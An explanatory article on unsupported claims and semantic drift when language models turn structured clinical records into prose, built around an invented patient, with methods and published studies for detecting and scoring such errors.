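# Semantic drift and unsupported claims when language models rewrite clinical data summaries, and how to detect them

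## How recorded health data becomes a rewritten summary

Hospitals, laboratories and wearable devices store much of their patient information as numbers and codes in fixed fields, called structured data. Few people can read this data easily, so developers use large language models to turn it into prose for clinicians who have a few minutes to prepare for a visit and for patients who want to know what a result means.

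The source record is the patient data behind a summary, and the only thing the summary's claims can be checked against. The rewrite is the prose that a language model produces from the source record or from a plain summary of it. This prose tends to read well whether or not it is right. The model may add an unsupported claim, which is a statement that the data do not back. It may also change the clinical meaning without inventing anything, for instance by making a doubtful result sound certain. Semantic drift is the general term for a change of clinical meaning between the data and the prose.

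### What a structured record holds

A widely used format for such data is FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 for exchanging health records. HL7's *Resource Observation*, the part of the standard that covers measurements, gives each measurement its own entry with named fields. These fields hold a code for the type of measurement, the value with its unit, the time to which the value applies, and the reference range, which gives low and high limits as a guide to interpretation. Other fields hold a flag such as "high" or "low", comments, and the reason a value is missing. A blood pressure reading is a single entry with two components, systolic pressure (when the heart contracts) and diastolic pressure (between beats).

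A shared code lets different hospitals identify the same test in the same way. LOINC's *Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma*, an entry in an international catalogue of test codes, assigns 2823-3 to potassium in the liquid part of the blood and gives millimoles per litre (mmol/L) as the example unit.

A FHIR measurement has only two required fields, the code and the status (preliminary or final, for example). A valid entry can lack a reference range, a comment or even a value. FHIR has a field for marking missing values, but it helps only where an entry exists. If a patient skips an evening blood pressure reading, there may be no entry, and a program can then find the gap only by comparing the entries with the schedule.

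HL7 tells implementers to record a clinical diagnosis as a Condition, a separate type of entry from a measurement, though it grants that the two sometimes overlap. A blood pressure of 148/86 and a diagnosis of "hypertension" (persistently high blood pressure) therefore belong in different parts of the record. Those parts can also be unreliable in different ways. In *EHRSummarizer*, a design for summarising FHIR records, Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues (2026) warn that problem lists, the running lists of a patient's diagnoses, may be outdated or incomplete. They add that a medication order does not prove that the patient takes the drug.

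The following record is invented. The same patient serves as the example in every later section.

| Part of the record | Contents (invented) |
|---|---|
| Patient | 67 years old |
| Home blood pressure, last 14 days | 22 of 28 expected readings; mean 148/86 mmHg |
| Home blood pressure, previous 14 days | Mean 139/84 mmHg |
| Potassium | 5.3 mmol/L; reference range 3.5 to 5.1; laboratory comment "possible haemolysis" |
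| Medication | Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily |
| Problem list | Does not mention hypertension |

Haemolysis is the bursting of red blood cells, which often happens while someone draws or transports a blood sample. The potassium concentration inside red cells is 25 times that in normal plasma, according to University Hospitals Sussex's laboratory guide *Potassium (serum)*, so burst cells release potassium into the sample and raise the result. *Hemolysis Holdup*, published on the US government's patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes potassium results as extremely sensitive to haemolysis, even at the lowest degree that an analyser reports. The laboratory's comment therefore means that the patient's true potassium may be lower than 5.3.

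Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a drug that relaxes blood vessels. Doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, but also for heart failure and after a heart attack. ACE inhibitors can raise potassium levels.

### From record to reader

A summary of this patient begins with a program that fetches the relevant entries. An empty result can mislead because it has several possible causes. Kazemzadeh and colleagues propose labeling every part of the record to show whether the program found data, searched and found nothing, could not search because the hospital's system does not offer that type of entry, met an error, or never searched. Without the label, a failed search for allergies makes it look as if the patient has none. They report no test of this design.

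Next, ordinary code computes facts. For the invented patient, it would count 22 readings out of 28, average them, and subtract the earlier means to get a rise of 9 mmHg systolic and 2 mmHg diastolic. It would also find that potassium is 0.2 mmol/L above the upper limit. The fact list consists of the values, comparisons and statements that the model may then put into words.

*Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from Eight Sleep, a sleep-technology company. For one night in February 2026, code compared the user's heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats), 34.2 milliseconds, with a baseline of 41.3. It calculated a 17% fall and selected that measure to report. The code also determined which explanations the text could offer, so late caffeine, for example, could appear as a cause only if the user had logged it. A single call to a language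 model then produced the wording.

Some systems skip the computing step. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) gave language models 500 partly synthetic menstrual health records, with fields for cycle timing, sleep, heart rate and symptoms, and asked for patient summaries. The model then has to interpret the values as well as put them into words.

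In the third step the model writes. Suppose that for the invented patient it returns this:

> This patient's hypertension is worsening despite lisinopril, with home readings up sharply to 149/86. Hyperkalaemia, caused by lisinopril, needs urgent attention.

(Hyperkalaemia is an abnormally high level of potassium in the blood.) The rewrite contains several different errors, which later sections take apart.

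The last step is someone reading the summary. A clinician may be able to open the full record in a few clicks, but may not do so. A patient may have little else to go on and less training to question what the summary says.

### Rules and templates before language models

Long before language models, programs used hand-written rules and stock sentence patterns to turn patient data into text. Reiter, Gatt and colleagues describe one from the late 2000s, BT-45, in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*. It summarised about 45 minutes of data on a baby in intensive care. The data included heart rate, blood oxygen and other signals at one-second intervals, plus events such as a transfusion.

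BT-45 worked in four stages. Signal analysis found spikes and other patterns in the sensor data. Data abstraction grouped related events, so three insertions and removals of a venous line within a short time became one failed procedure. Document planning chose what to mention, mostly using rules about medical importance, and the final stage produced the English sentences. Grouping could lose information even without a language model. In a sample that Reiter and colleagues picked for its poor quality, BT-45 reported three failed attempts to insert a line "at 13:53", but the attempts were logged at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08.

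Researchers wanted text because, in a 2005 experiment, medical staff were more likely to choose the correct treatment from a human-written summary than from a graph. Some of those summaries took several hours to write, which made them impractical for routine care. Reiter and colleagues tested whether BT-45 could replace them. Thirty-five doctors and nurses each saw 24 cases, a third as graphs, a third as human text and a third as BT-45 text, and had three minutes per case to pick from 18 possible actions. Their score was the proportion of appropriate actions they picked minus the proportion of inappropriate ones. Human text scored 0.39 on average, BT-45 0.34 and graphs 0.33, with no significant difference between the last two.

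Much of BT-45's shortfall was in its narrative. In one case it gave the baby's core temperature as 36.4 and the peripheral temperature as 34.0, then reported in a separate paragraph that the peripheral temperature had fallen to 33.4. The human writer covered both in one sentence, saying that the baby was "warm centrally" while the peripheral temperature drifted down. Fluency was meant to add sentences like this, which relate one measurement to another and give the reader the overall picture. But such sentences also add interpretation, since "warm centrally" is a judgement about 36.4 degrees and the temperature data contain only the number.

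Hunter, Freer and colleagues tested a successor, *BT-Nurse*, on a working ward in Edinburgh. It generated summaries of twelve-hour nursing shifts from live records, and nurses rated them in 165 trials, each with one nurse reading one summary. The nurses found the text understandable in 90% of trials, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. They commented far more often on missing content than on language. Some of the wrong content came from errors in the patient data, but most came from software bugs. For example, the system misread a database table and so sometimes listed problems that staff had already resolved. A programmer can find such a bug and fix it for all later summaries.

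Such control took a lot of work. BT-Nurse covered only two of the ten physiological systems in its shift summaries, and its medical rules came from long sessions with a consultant and a senior nurse. A language model can write about kidney function or nutrition without anyone writing rules for them, and it can switch from a clinician's vocabulary to a patient's on request. But when one of its sentences is wrong, there is usually no single rule to fix.

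### Where such rewrites are in use

Summaries appeal to clinicians because patient records are overfull. Epic, a US supplier of health record software, has a feature called Insights that condenses a patient's chart before a visit. Epic reported that clinicians use it more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November 2025 figure. The company announced this when it launched a charting tool, which Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) dates to February. Otto (2026) reported in January that Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, had built its own chat tool for reviewing records before appointments.

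Use in Europe is smaller in scale but better described. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, followed a university hospital's assistant, which draws on structured patient data, documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, summarising, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70% of interactions. After the hospital opened the tool to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months. These figures do not measure whether the summaries were correct.

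Patients read such text too, sometimes after a clinician has checked it. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, a model drafts plain-language comments on laboratory and imaging results, which clinicians can edit before sending. The health system reports more than 55,000 messages so far. It also reports that patients asked 32% fewer follow-up questions when clinicians started from the draft, although clinicians may have chosen the draft for simpler results. Using the draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment.

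Other patients get the rewritten summary directly, without going through a clinician. In July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* that adult users in the United States could connect their medical records and Apple Health data, then ask the chatbot to compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since their last appointment. OpenAI warns that connected data may be incomplete or out of date, such as when a medication stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

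Research has mostly looked at a related task, summarising clinical notes and reports. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues reviewed 30 studies from 2019 to mid-2024, 17 of them on radiology reports. Of the 15 studies that stated the form of their input, 13 used only free text and two also used structured data. The review excluded studies without free text, so it cannot show how rare work on purely structured data was. The difference between the tasks still matters when reading this evidence, because a note already contains a clinician's written interpretation, whereas a model summarising a table of readings has to do much of the interpretation itself.

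### Claims, entailment and LLM judges

A rewrite must be split into claims before it can be checked. A claim is one checkable statement, and it is atomic when it can't usefully be split further. "Potassium was 5.3 mmol/L, above the laboratory's range" contains two atomic claims, one about the value and one about its relation to the range. If only one of them is right, a checker that treats the sentence as a single unit can't accurately mark it correct or incorrect.

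One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. The first text is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. For example, the premise "Potassium 5.3 mmol/L, reference range 3.5 to 5.1" entails "The potassium result is above the range" and contradicts "The potassium result is within the range". It is neutral towards "The patient has kidney disease", which could be true or false given that premise.

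Ayadi and colleagues scored each summary by the share of its atomic claims that the record didn't support. They joined all the filled fields of the record into one text as the premise, then used a classifier trained on medical text to label each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. Only entailed claims counted as supported. A summary with eight claims, one contradicted and one neutral, would score 2/8, or 0.25.

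An LLM judge, which does a similar job, is a general language model prompted to decide whether the evidence it is shown supports a claim. Ayadi and colleagues used one for a different question, having it rate the tone of each summary from reassuring (0) to alarming (1), regardless of whether alarm was justified. The verdict depends on what the prompt includes. If the prompt gives the invented patient's potassium value and range but leaves out the laboratory's comment, the judge has no evidence that the result is in doubt.

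## What makes a claim unsupported

A claim is supported if the source record entails it. This has to be judged against the whole record because one entry can weaken another, as the laboratory's comment about haemolysis weakens the potassium result. A record can state a claim, imply it, contradict it or do none of these. The table shows each relation for the invented patient.

| Relation | Claim in the rewrite | Reason |
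|---|---|---|
| States | "Potassium was 5.3 mmol/L" | The value is an entry in the record |
| Implies | "Six of the expected blood pressure readings are missing" | 28 minus 22 is 6 |
| Silent | "Lisinopril raised the potassium" | No entry gives a cause |
| Contradicts | "Home readings averaged 149/86" | The recorded mean is 148/86 |

A claim is unsupported if it is neither stated in the record nor implied by it. A checker can correct a value that contradicts the record by copying the right one. If the record lacks the relevant information, the checker has to remove the claim unless a clinician can supply evidence from elsewhere.

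The invented problem list does not mention hypertension. Because problem lists are often incomplete, this omission does not contradict a claim that the patient has hypertension, and it does not support "no history of hypertension" either. It supports only the statement that the problem list does not mention hypertension.

Whether a claim counts as unsupported also depends on which parts of the patient's record the checker compares it with. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two senior medical students check 100 summaries written by doctors for patients leaving hospital and 100 written by models. The students compared each summary with a single section of the clinical notes. By that standard, the doctors' summaries contained unsupported facts too. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that these are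 usually not mistakes, since a doctor may know things from another part of the chart or things that nobody wrote down.

### What a record implies and what it makes likely

Arithmetic, comparison with a printed reference range, and the use of an exact synonym are safe steps from record to claim, but they still need checking when a language model performs them. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a system for hospitals in Taiwan in which the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the source record. A correct average would count as implied by the recorded temperatures, but a nurse can check it only by recalculating it. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and had nurses confirm each note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, and the system now displays the recorded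 vital signs directly.

Inferring a disease from a drug is less safe. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each sentence of a hospital discharge summary against the patient's diagnoses, medications, test results and other records, and gives it one of four grades. The system first looks for conflicts and grades any conflicting sentence E4. Of the remaining sentences, those with support below a set threshold get E3. Above the threshold, a sentence gets E1 if an entry backs it explicitly and E2 if the backing is indirect. The system treats only E3 and E4 as errors.

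Their example of E2 is a claim that a patient has diabetes, when the record shows long-term use of the diabetes drug metformin but no diagnosis. A claim of hypertension inferred from a lisinopril prescription would probably pass in the same way. But lisinopril has other uses, so the prescription makes hypertension likely but not certain, and the claim is unsupported under the definition at the start of this section.

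### Faithfulness and truth

A rewrite is faithful if it agrees with its source record, but it can still be wrong about the patient. If a patient stopped taking lisinopril last month and nobody updated the medication list, "takes lisinopril" is faithful to the record but false, and comparing the rewrite with the record won't reveal the error.

A claim can also be true but unsupported. "Caused by lisinopril" is medically plausible and may be true, but the record contains no statement about the cause, and the laboratory's comment raises another possible explanation, a damaged sample. The claim is therefore unsupported whatever a repeat test would show.

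Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. That definition suits a chatbot answering general questions, where there may be no patient record to compare with. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), on a system for detecting medical hallucinations, separates contradicting the patient's own data, getting a medical fact wrong, and making a diagnostic, prognostic or treatment claim that goes beyond the evidence. "Caused by lisinopril" belongs in the last category.

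*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains any claim for which the reference text does not give sufficient evidence. It fails the factual-correctness test only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is false. Adding a true claim that the reference does not support therefore fails only the faithfulness test.

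They measured how much the choice matters, using general-knowledge questions with no clinical content. People labelled 900 model answers for factual correctness, and LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. On 300 answers from one model, GPT-5.4 prompted to assess faithfulness flagged 110 that the human annotator had accepted and missed one that the annotator had rejected. When prompted to assess factual correctness on the same 300 answers, it flagged 20 accepted answers and missed 13 rejected ones. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the judge applied.

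Valjakka and colleagues grant that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. It is also the more practical target for patient data, because a checker can test a claim about a patient only against the record. The paper's annotators could look up a disputed fact, but no outside source explains why one patient's potassium was 5.3 on one day.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the literature sorts unsupported claims into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations. The terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from the source. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article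 described him only as a candidate's likely rival, which is intrinsic. Another correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which is extrinsic because the article did not mention the year.

Three annotators judged each summary of 500 articles. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from four systems contained a hallucination, and most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. Hallucinations also appeared in 77% of the summaries by the BBC's own journalists, who knew things that their articles did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether true additions should count as errors, and favoured allowing them. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong, which counts against that position. The systems were far weaker than current models, so that percentage could be very different today.

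Later authors often use "intrinsic" to mean "contradicts the source", but the original 2020 definition is wider. Under that definition, the claim that lisinopril caused the high potassium is arguably intrinsic, because the drug and the potassium result are both in the record and the rewrite links them in a way the record does not justify. If "intrinsic" means contradiction, the claim must be extrinsic, because the record does not give a cause. Asking whether the record contradicts a claim or does not address it avoids the ambiguity.

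### Four hard cases

A potassium of 5.3, when the laboratory's upper limit is 5.1, supports "the potassium result was high" but not, in this record, "the patient has hyperkalaemia". Readers will normally take "hyperkalaemia" to describe the patient's blood rather than only the test result, and the laboratory has warned that this sample may not reflect the patient's blood because of haemolysis. Without that warning, the claim would be better supported but still debatable, because clinicians do not all use the laboratory's upper limit as the cut-off for the term.

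"Hypertension" has more behind it than the prescription. The home readings averaged 148/86, and a doctor looking at those readings and the lisinopril together would probably suspect the disease. A suspicion is still not an entry in the record. The rewrite can give the doctor the same grounds by reporting the readings and the drug. (Disease names carry risks of their own, which a later section covers.)

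A lay explanation such as "Potassium is a mineral that helps nerves and muscles work" appears nowhere in the record, but it is a different kind of claim because it is not about the patient. Hegselmann and colleagues sensibly had their annotators treat the notes as the only truth about the patient, but allow general medical knowledge and routine advice such as "please take your medications as prescribed". The annotators used a separate label, "incorrect fact", for statements that conflicted with medical knowledge, such as telling a patient who has just had a seizure that driving is fine.

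A weakness of the rule is that position can turn general knowledge into a claim about the patient. "Lisinopril can raise potassium" is a true general statement, but most people would read it as the explanation if it came directly after "your potassium was high".

For the last case, suppose the record also included a sodium result of 140 mmol/L, with a reference range of 135 to 145. The numbers support "sodium was normal", but "sodium was reassuring" adds a judgement that depends on what the doctor was worried about. A doctor worried about blood pressure would learn little from a normal sodium result. If a clinician had written "reassuring" in a comment, the rewrite could repeat it with attribution. Otherwise the word is unsupported, though few checkers would catch it because the number beside it is correct.

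### The dispute over strictness

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted any sentence in a generated note as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. They generated 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and two doctors checked every sentence. The doctors found 191 hallucinations among 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and judged that 84 of them could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Twenty of the 191 concerned causality. One of the prompts told the model not to link a condition to a cause unless the physician had done so, which would have ruled out "caused by lisinopril".

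In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) think that evaluators who apply strict rules penalize good clinical writing. They work at Augnito, which sells documentation software to clinicians, and they studied SOAP notes, a standard format with sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. Doctors are supposed to interpret when they write the assessment. The researchers argue that if evaluators count every interpretation as an error, developers will train models to leave out reasoning that the note needs.

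In one study, a model wrote notes from 100 consultation transcripts, and two versions of an LLM judge scored them. The strict version flagged any claim not explicitly stated in the transcript. The looser version accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician might reasonably draw, and it could consult medical terminologies and lists of drug names. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% with the strict judge, 9.1% with the looser one and 10.4% with human reviewers.

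Part of the gap arises because the strict judge interpreted claims very literally. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug Zestril, its brand name, and rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study asked whether the transcript contained evidence for a sentence, which leaves room for synonyms. The 1.47% and 35.2% are not comparable, since the models, prompts and scoring all differed. A judge can accept "lisinopril" for Zestril without accepting inferred diagnoses, and the averages do not show how much of the fall came from accepting each kind of claim.

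The looser judge accepted much more than synonyms. In the transcript printed in the paper, a man describes burning stomach pain after months of ibuprofen. The doctor orders tests, stops the ibuprofen and starts a drug to protect the stomach, but names no diagnosis. The generated note lists "peptic ulcer disease" and "gastroesophageal reflux disease" without a qualifier such as "likely", and the judge accepted both. It also accepted a possible specialist referral that the doctor never mentioned. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs.

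The same note has errors that the paper's claim-by-claim table leaves out. It gives the patient's age as 54, which appears nowhere in the transcript. He said he had smoked for about fifteen years, but the note records this as "15 pack-year". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and nobody had asked how much he smoked.

The similar averages, 9.1% and 10.4%, also do not show that the judge and the humans agreed about any particular claim, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims while flagging different ones. The paper acknowledges one doctor for checking the notes.

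Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, give a different reason for not counting every addition as an error. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who recommend cancer treatment based on a tumour's genetic changes. Its written conclusions are so technical that a version for patients has to add explanations, and a strict rule would count the most useful sentences as errors.

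The scheme sorts errors into factual errors, omissions, noise (unnecessary or misleading content) and language errors. Each error is also "internal" if it concerns the board's document, or "external" if it concerns general medical knowledge. A missing explanation can also count as an error. Seven oncologists used the scheme to assess patient versions of 25 real cases. The model Llama-3.3-70B wrote two versions of each case, one from a prompt without an example and one from a prompt that included example passages written by an expert. The oncologists found at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, in 5 of the 25 versions written without the example and 10 of the 25 written with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the example may have caused some of the errors. In one case, the board had recommended assessing the patient for a clinical trial,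 but the model instead recommended olaparib, a cancer drug that appeared only in the example.

The scheme catches the olaparib error because the board had recommended something else. It is less reliable at catching claims about things the source doesn't mention. A factual error must contradict either the source document or established medical knowledge, and "caused by lisinopril" contradicts neither. An oncologist could still mark it as misleading noise, but the definition of a factual error doesn't require that.

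The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because both can accept synonyms and the tumour-board scheme's explanations are mostly not claims about the patient. They do disagree about inferences about the patient, and the strict side has the better case for rewrites of structured data. In a consultation, the doctor's questions and orders show what the doctor is thinking, and the same doctor can correct the note before signing it. A table of readings contains much less of that reasoning, and readers can't tell an inferred diagnosis from a recorded one once it is written in fluent prose. A strict rule loses fairly little here, because the rewrite can usually report the evidence and leave the inference to the clinician.

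### A rule for deciding

A reader can apply the definition in five steps:

1. Decide which entries make up the source record.
2. Ask whether the claim is about this patient. If it is general, check it against medical knowledge instead. If its position in the text suggests something about the patient, treat that suggestion as a separate claim and continue.
3. Look for an entry that conflicts with the claim. If there is one, the record contradicts the claim.
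4. Look for entries that make the claim true with the help of nothing more than arithmetic, unit conversion, synonyms and definitions. If they exist, the record supports the claim.
5. Treat anything left over as unsupported, however plausible it is. Replace it with the recorded facts behind it, or give it to a clinician with a label saying that it is an inference.

The claim "Hyperkalaemia, caused by lisinopril" fails at the fourth step. A replacement might be "Potassium was 5.3 mmol/L, above the laboratory's range, but the laboratory noted possible haemolysis. The patient takes lisinopril."

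Even this version needs judgement. Putting the drug next to the result hints that the drug caused it, which the second step is meant to catch. A clinician would probably want to see the two together, but a patient might conclude that the tablets are to blame and stop taking them. The fourth step also needs judgement, because one doctor may read "hyperkalaemia" as simply the term for a high potassium result and another may read it as a diagnosis. Clinicians do disagree in practice about whether a claim is supported.

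## Semantic drift: how meaning changes without an invented fact

A rewrite can pass the five steps above on every claim and still mislead. Here is one for the invented patient:

> Potassium was 5.3 mmol/L, above the laboratory's range of 3.5 to 5.1. Home blood pressure averaged 148/86 over the last 14 days, up from 139/84 over the previous 14. The patient takes lisinopril 10 mg daily.

The record supports every statement in the rewrite, but the rewrite leaves out the laboratory's note of possible haemolysis. A doctor who reads only the rewrite will probably think that the patient's potassium is high, and may start to suspect the lisinopril, while one who reads the record will first wonder whether the sample was reliable. The rewrite also omits that six of the 28 expected blood pressure readings are missing.

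Both omissions are semantic drift because they change the clinical meaning. Unsupported claims also cause drift, and so can a lost hedge, a change of emphasis, or a word that overstates a finding's urgency. One way to detect drift is to ask whether a competent reader would believe or do something different after reading the rewrite instead of the record. This is harder to check than entailment because the answer depends on the reader as well as the two texts.

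Linguists also use "semantic drift" for words whose meaning shifts over time. *Semantic Echo Pathways (SEP)*, by James, Monteiro and Fellenz (2026), compared groups of related words in research abstracts, clinical texts and public health claims. For "infection", the clinical group included the drug ritonavir, while the matching group from public health claims included "government" and "mayor". The largest shift was between scientific and public texts, although Ayadi and colleagues cite the study as showing that drift is greatest when medical concepts pass from clinical to public discourse. None of the texts was a rewrite of another, so the study cannot show how much meaning a single patient's summary loses when it is rewritten.

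### Five kinds of drift

Ayadi and colleagues divide drift into five categories. The last column of the table applies each one to the invented patient.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the study | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness violation | The record does not support a claim about the body | Reporting raised heart rate variability when the record has only temperature | "Home readings averaged 149/86" |
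| Epistemic misalignment | An uncertain observation becomes a definite statement | "Your cycle is irregular" instead of "may be irregular" | "The patient's potassium is high" |
| Diagnostic overreach | The text implies a disease without evidence | Suggesting endometriosis because of mild cramps | "Hypertension is worsening" |
| Omission drift | A clinically relevant nuance disappears | Dropping a confidence score | No mention of possible haemolysis |
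| Urgency misalignment | The wording alarms or reassures too much | "This is completely normal" about an ambiguous fall in heart rate variability | "Needs urgent attention" |

The categories overlap. Deleting "possible haemolysis" is an omission, but it also makes a doubtful result look definite and the potassium sound more urgent. Adding the category scores together could therefore count one deletion three times, so the categories are more useful as a list of things to look for.

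### An experiment with 500 synthetic records

The study by Ayadi and colleagues is one of the few to start from structured data. They generated their menstrual health records with a program because few real ones are publicly available. Each record covers one day. The program sampled a cycle length, worked out the phase, then sampled sleep, heart rate and other readings that depended on the phase and on each other. Poor sleep, for example, added 4 to 8 beats per minute to the resting heart rate. The program then hid some fields to imitate five types of user, from people who track two or three things to owners of advanced wearables that track nine to twelve. Each record also had a confidence score that reflected how complete the data were and how easy the phase was to identify.

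Three models, GPT-4o, the mid-sized Qwen2.5-14B and the small Phi-4-mini, summarised every record under three conditions, producing 4,500 summaries. The base prompt asked for a "friendly, patient-facing health summary using simple language". The constrained prompt had five rules, roughly one for each category of drift: make only supported claims, hedge when confidence is low, avoid diagnoses, keep important qualifiers and use a balanced tone. The third condition kept these rules and added retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program supplied up to three plain-language definitions of medical terms from a large collection.

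The faithfulness score is the share of unsupported claims in a summary. In symbols, A is the set of claims, |A| is their number, and S(a) is 1 if the classifier finds claim a supported and 0 if not:

M_faith = (1 / |A|) × Σ (1 − S(a))

The omission score reverses the direction of the check. Code turns each filled field on a fixed list of important fields into a short statement, and the classifier tests whether the summary entails that statement:

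M_omit = (important fields that the summary does not entail) / (important fields that the record contains)

The rewrite at the start of this section contains five claims, about the potassium value, its relation to the range, the average blood pressure, the rise and the lisinopril. The record supports all five, so M_faith = 0/5 = 0. A list of important fields might have seven entries: the potassium value, its range, the laboratory's comment, the current blood pressure average, the number of readings behind it, the earlier average and the lisinopril. The rewrite covers five of these, so M_omit would be 2/7, or about 0.29.

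The omission score has two weaknesses. It weights every field equally, so a rewrite that kept the haemolysis comment and the number of readings but dropped the reference range and the earlier average would also score 0.29. It also depends on which fields are chosen for the list. If the list left out the comment and the number of readings, the misleading rewrite would get a perfect 0. Ayadi and colleagues, for example, describe the loss of a confidence score as omission drift, but they leave the confidence score off their list of important fields, so their metric cannot detect that loss.

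The table gives the average scores. Lower is better for the first three measures. Tone runs from reassuring (0) to alarming (1), and reading grade is the estimated US school grade a reader needs.

| Model and prompt | Unsupported claims | Uncertain claims made definite | Omitted fields | Tone | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, base | 0.264 | 0.293 | 0.219 | 0.170 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o, rules | 0.186 | 0.243 | 0.195 | 0.227 | 9.9 |
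| GPT-4o, rules and definitions | 0.152 | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.179 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.190 | 0.299 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rules | 0.165 | 0.275 | 0.147 | 0.270 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rules and definitions | 0.162 | 0.251 | 0.167 | 0.199 | 10.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, base | 0.273 | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.237 | 10.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, rules | 0.212 | 0.270 | 0.273 | 0.263 | 12.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, rules and definitions | 0.220 | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.181 | 12.3 |

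Across the three models, the share of unsupported claims fell from 0.242 with the base prompt to 0.188 with the rules and 0.178 with the rules and definitions. The last figure reflects a correction to how Ayadi and colleagues checked claims. They first compared every claim with the patient's record alone. The record does not define medical terms, so if a summary used a retrieved definition to explain heart rate variability, the classifier marked the explanation as unsupported. They then counted a claim as supported if either the record or the retrieved definitions entailed it, which substantially lowered the share of unsupported claims in that condition for all three models.

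The correction is sensible because a definition is not a claim about the patient, but it makes the comparison uneven. A model that explained heart rate variability from its own knowledge under the base prompt was still penalized for it. Some of the gap between the base prompt and the definitions condition may therefore come from the scoring. The correction does not affect the fall from 0.242 to 0.188, although the rules may have lowered the score partly by discouraging explanations.

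The rules also improved how summaries expressed uncertainty. Here the score covered only records with missing fields or low confidence, and counted a claim as definite if it contained no hedge such as "may" or "likely". The average score fell from 0.297 to 0.263 and then 0.248. A summary with no relevant claims scored 0, which probably made the base prompt look better than it was, because its summaries had the fewest such claims (1.17 on average, against 2.70 with rules and definitions).

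GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B omitted less, but Phi-4-mini omitted more with the rules than without them, and still more with the definitions. Ayadi and colleagues suspect that part of this increase comes from the metric. Phi-4-mini tended to write explanatory prose instead of restating values such as a resting heart rate of 71.3, and the classifier may have missed information that was still present in another form. A person would need to check a sample to determine how much the model left out.

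Grounding made the text harder to read. GPT-4o's summaries rose from a seventh-grade reading level to about tenth grade, and the rules caused most of the increase. The summaries also grew from about five sentences to nine, and the number of medical terms nearly doubled. The grade formula uses only sentence length and syllable counts, so it doesn't account for whether a long word is defined. The definitions may add less difficulty than the grades suggest, but the study did not test this with readers.

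These figures are better for comparing prompts than for estimating how often summaries contain errors. No clinician reviewed the records or checked the scores, and classifiers of this kind lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models were small even then, so a current model might make far fewer of these errors under any of the prompts.

### Tone and urgency

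The tone scores are the weakest part of the study. They come from a single LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody compared its ratings with a person's. The scale measures only how alarming the text sounds, but Ayadi and colleagues treat a lower score as better. Their own example of misplaced reassurance, "This is completely normal", would presumably score near 0 and so count as excellent.

The rules made all three models sound more alarming, even though one rule was to avoid panic. Hedges may sound worrying, which would explain why the scores for tone and uncertainty moved in opposite directions. Adding the definitions brought the tone scores back down.

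Checking a claim about urgency requires a clinical standard. North Bristol NHS Trust's *Hyperkalaemia in primary care* advises doctors to arrange an urgent repeat test when potassium is 6.0 mmol/L or higher, and an urgent hospital referral when it rises by more than 0.5 within 6 to 12 hours. The invented patient's result is 5.3, and the record contains no earlier result. By that guidance, "needs urgent attention" overstates the finding. "Nothing to worry about" would also be wrong, because the result is still unexplained.

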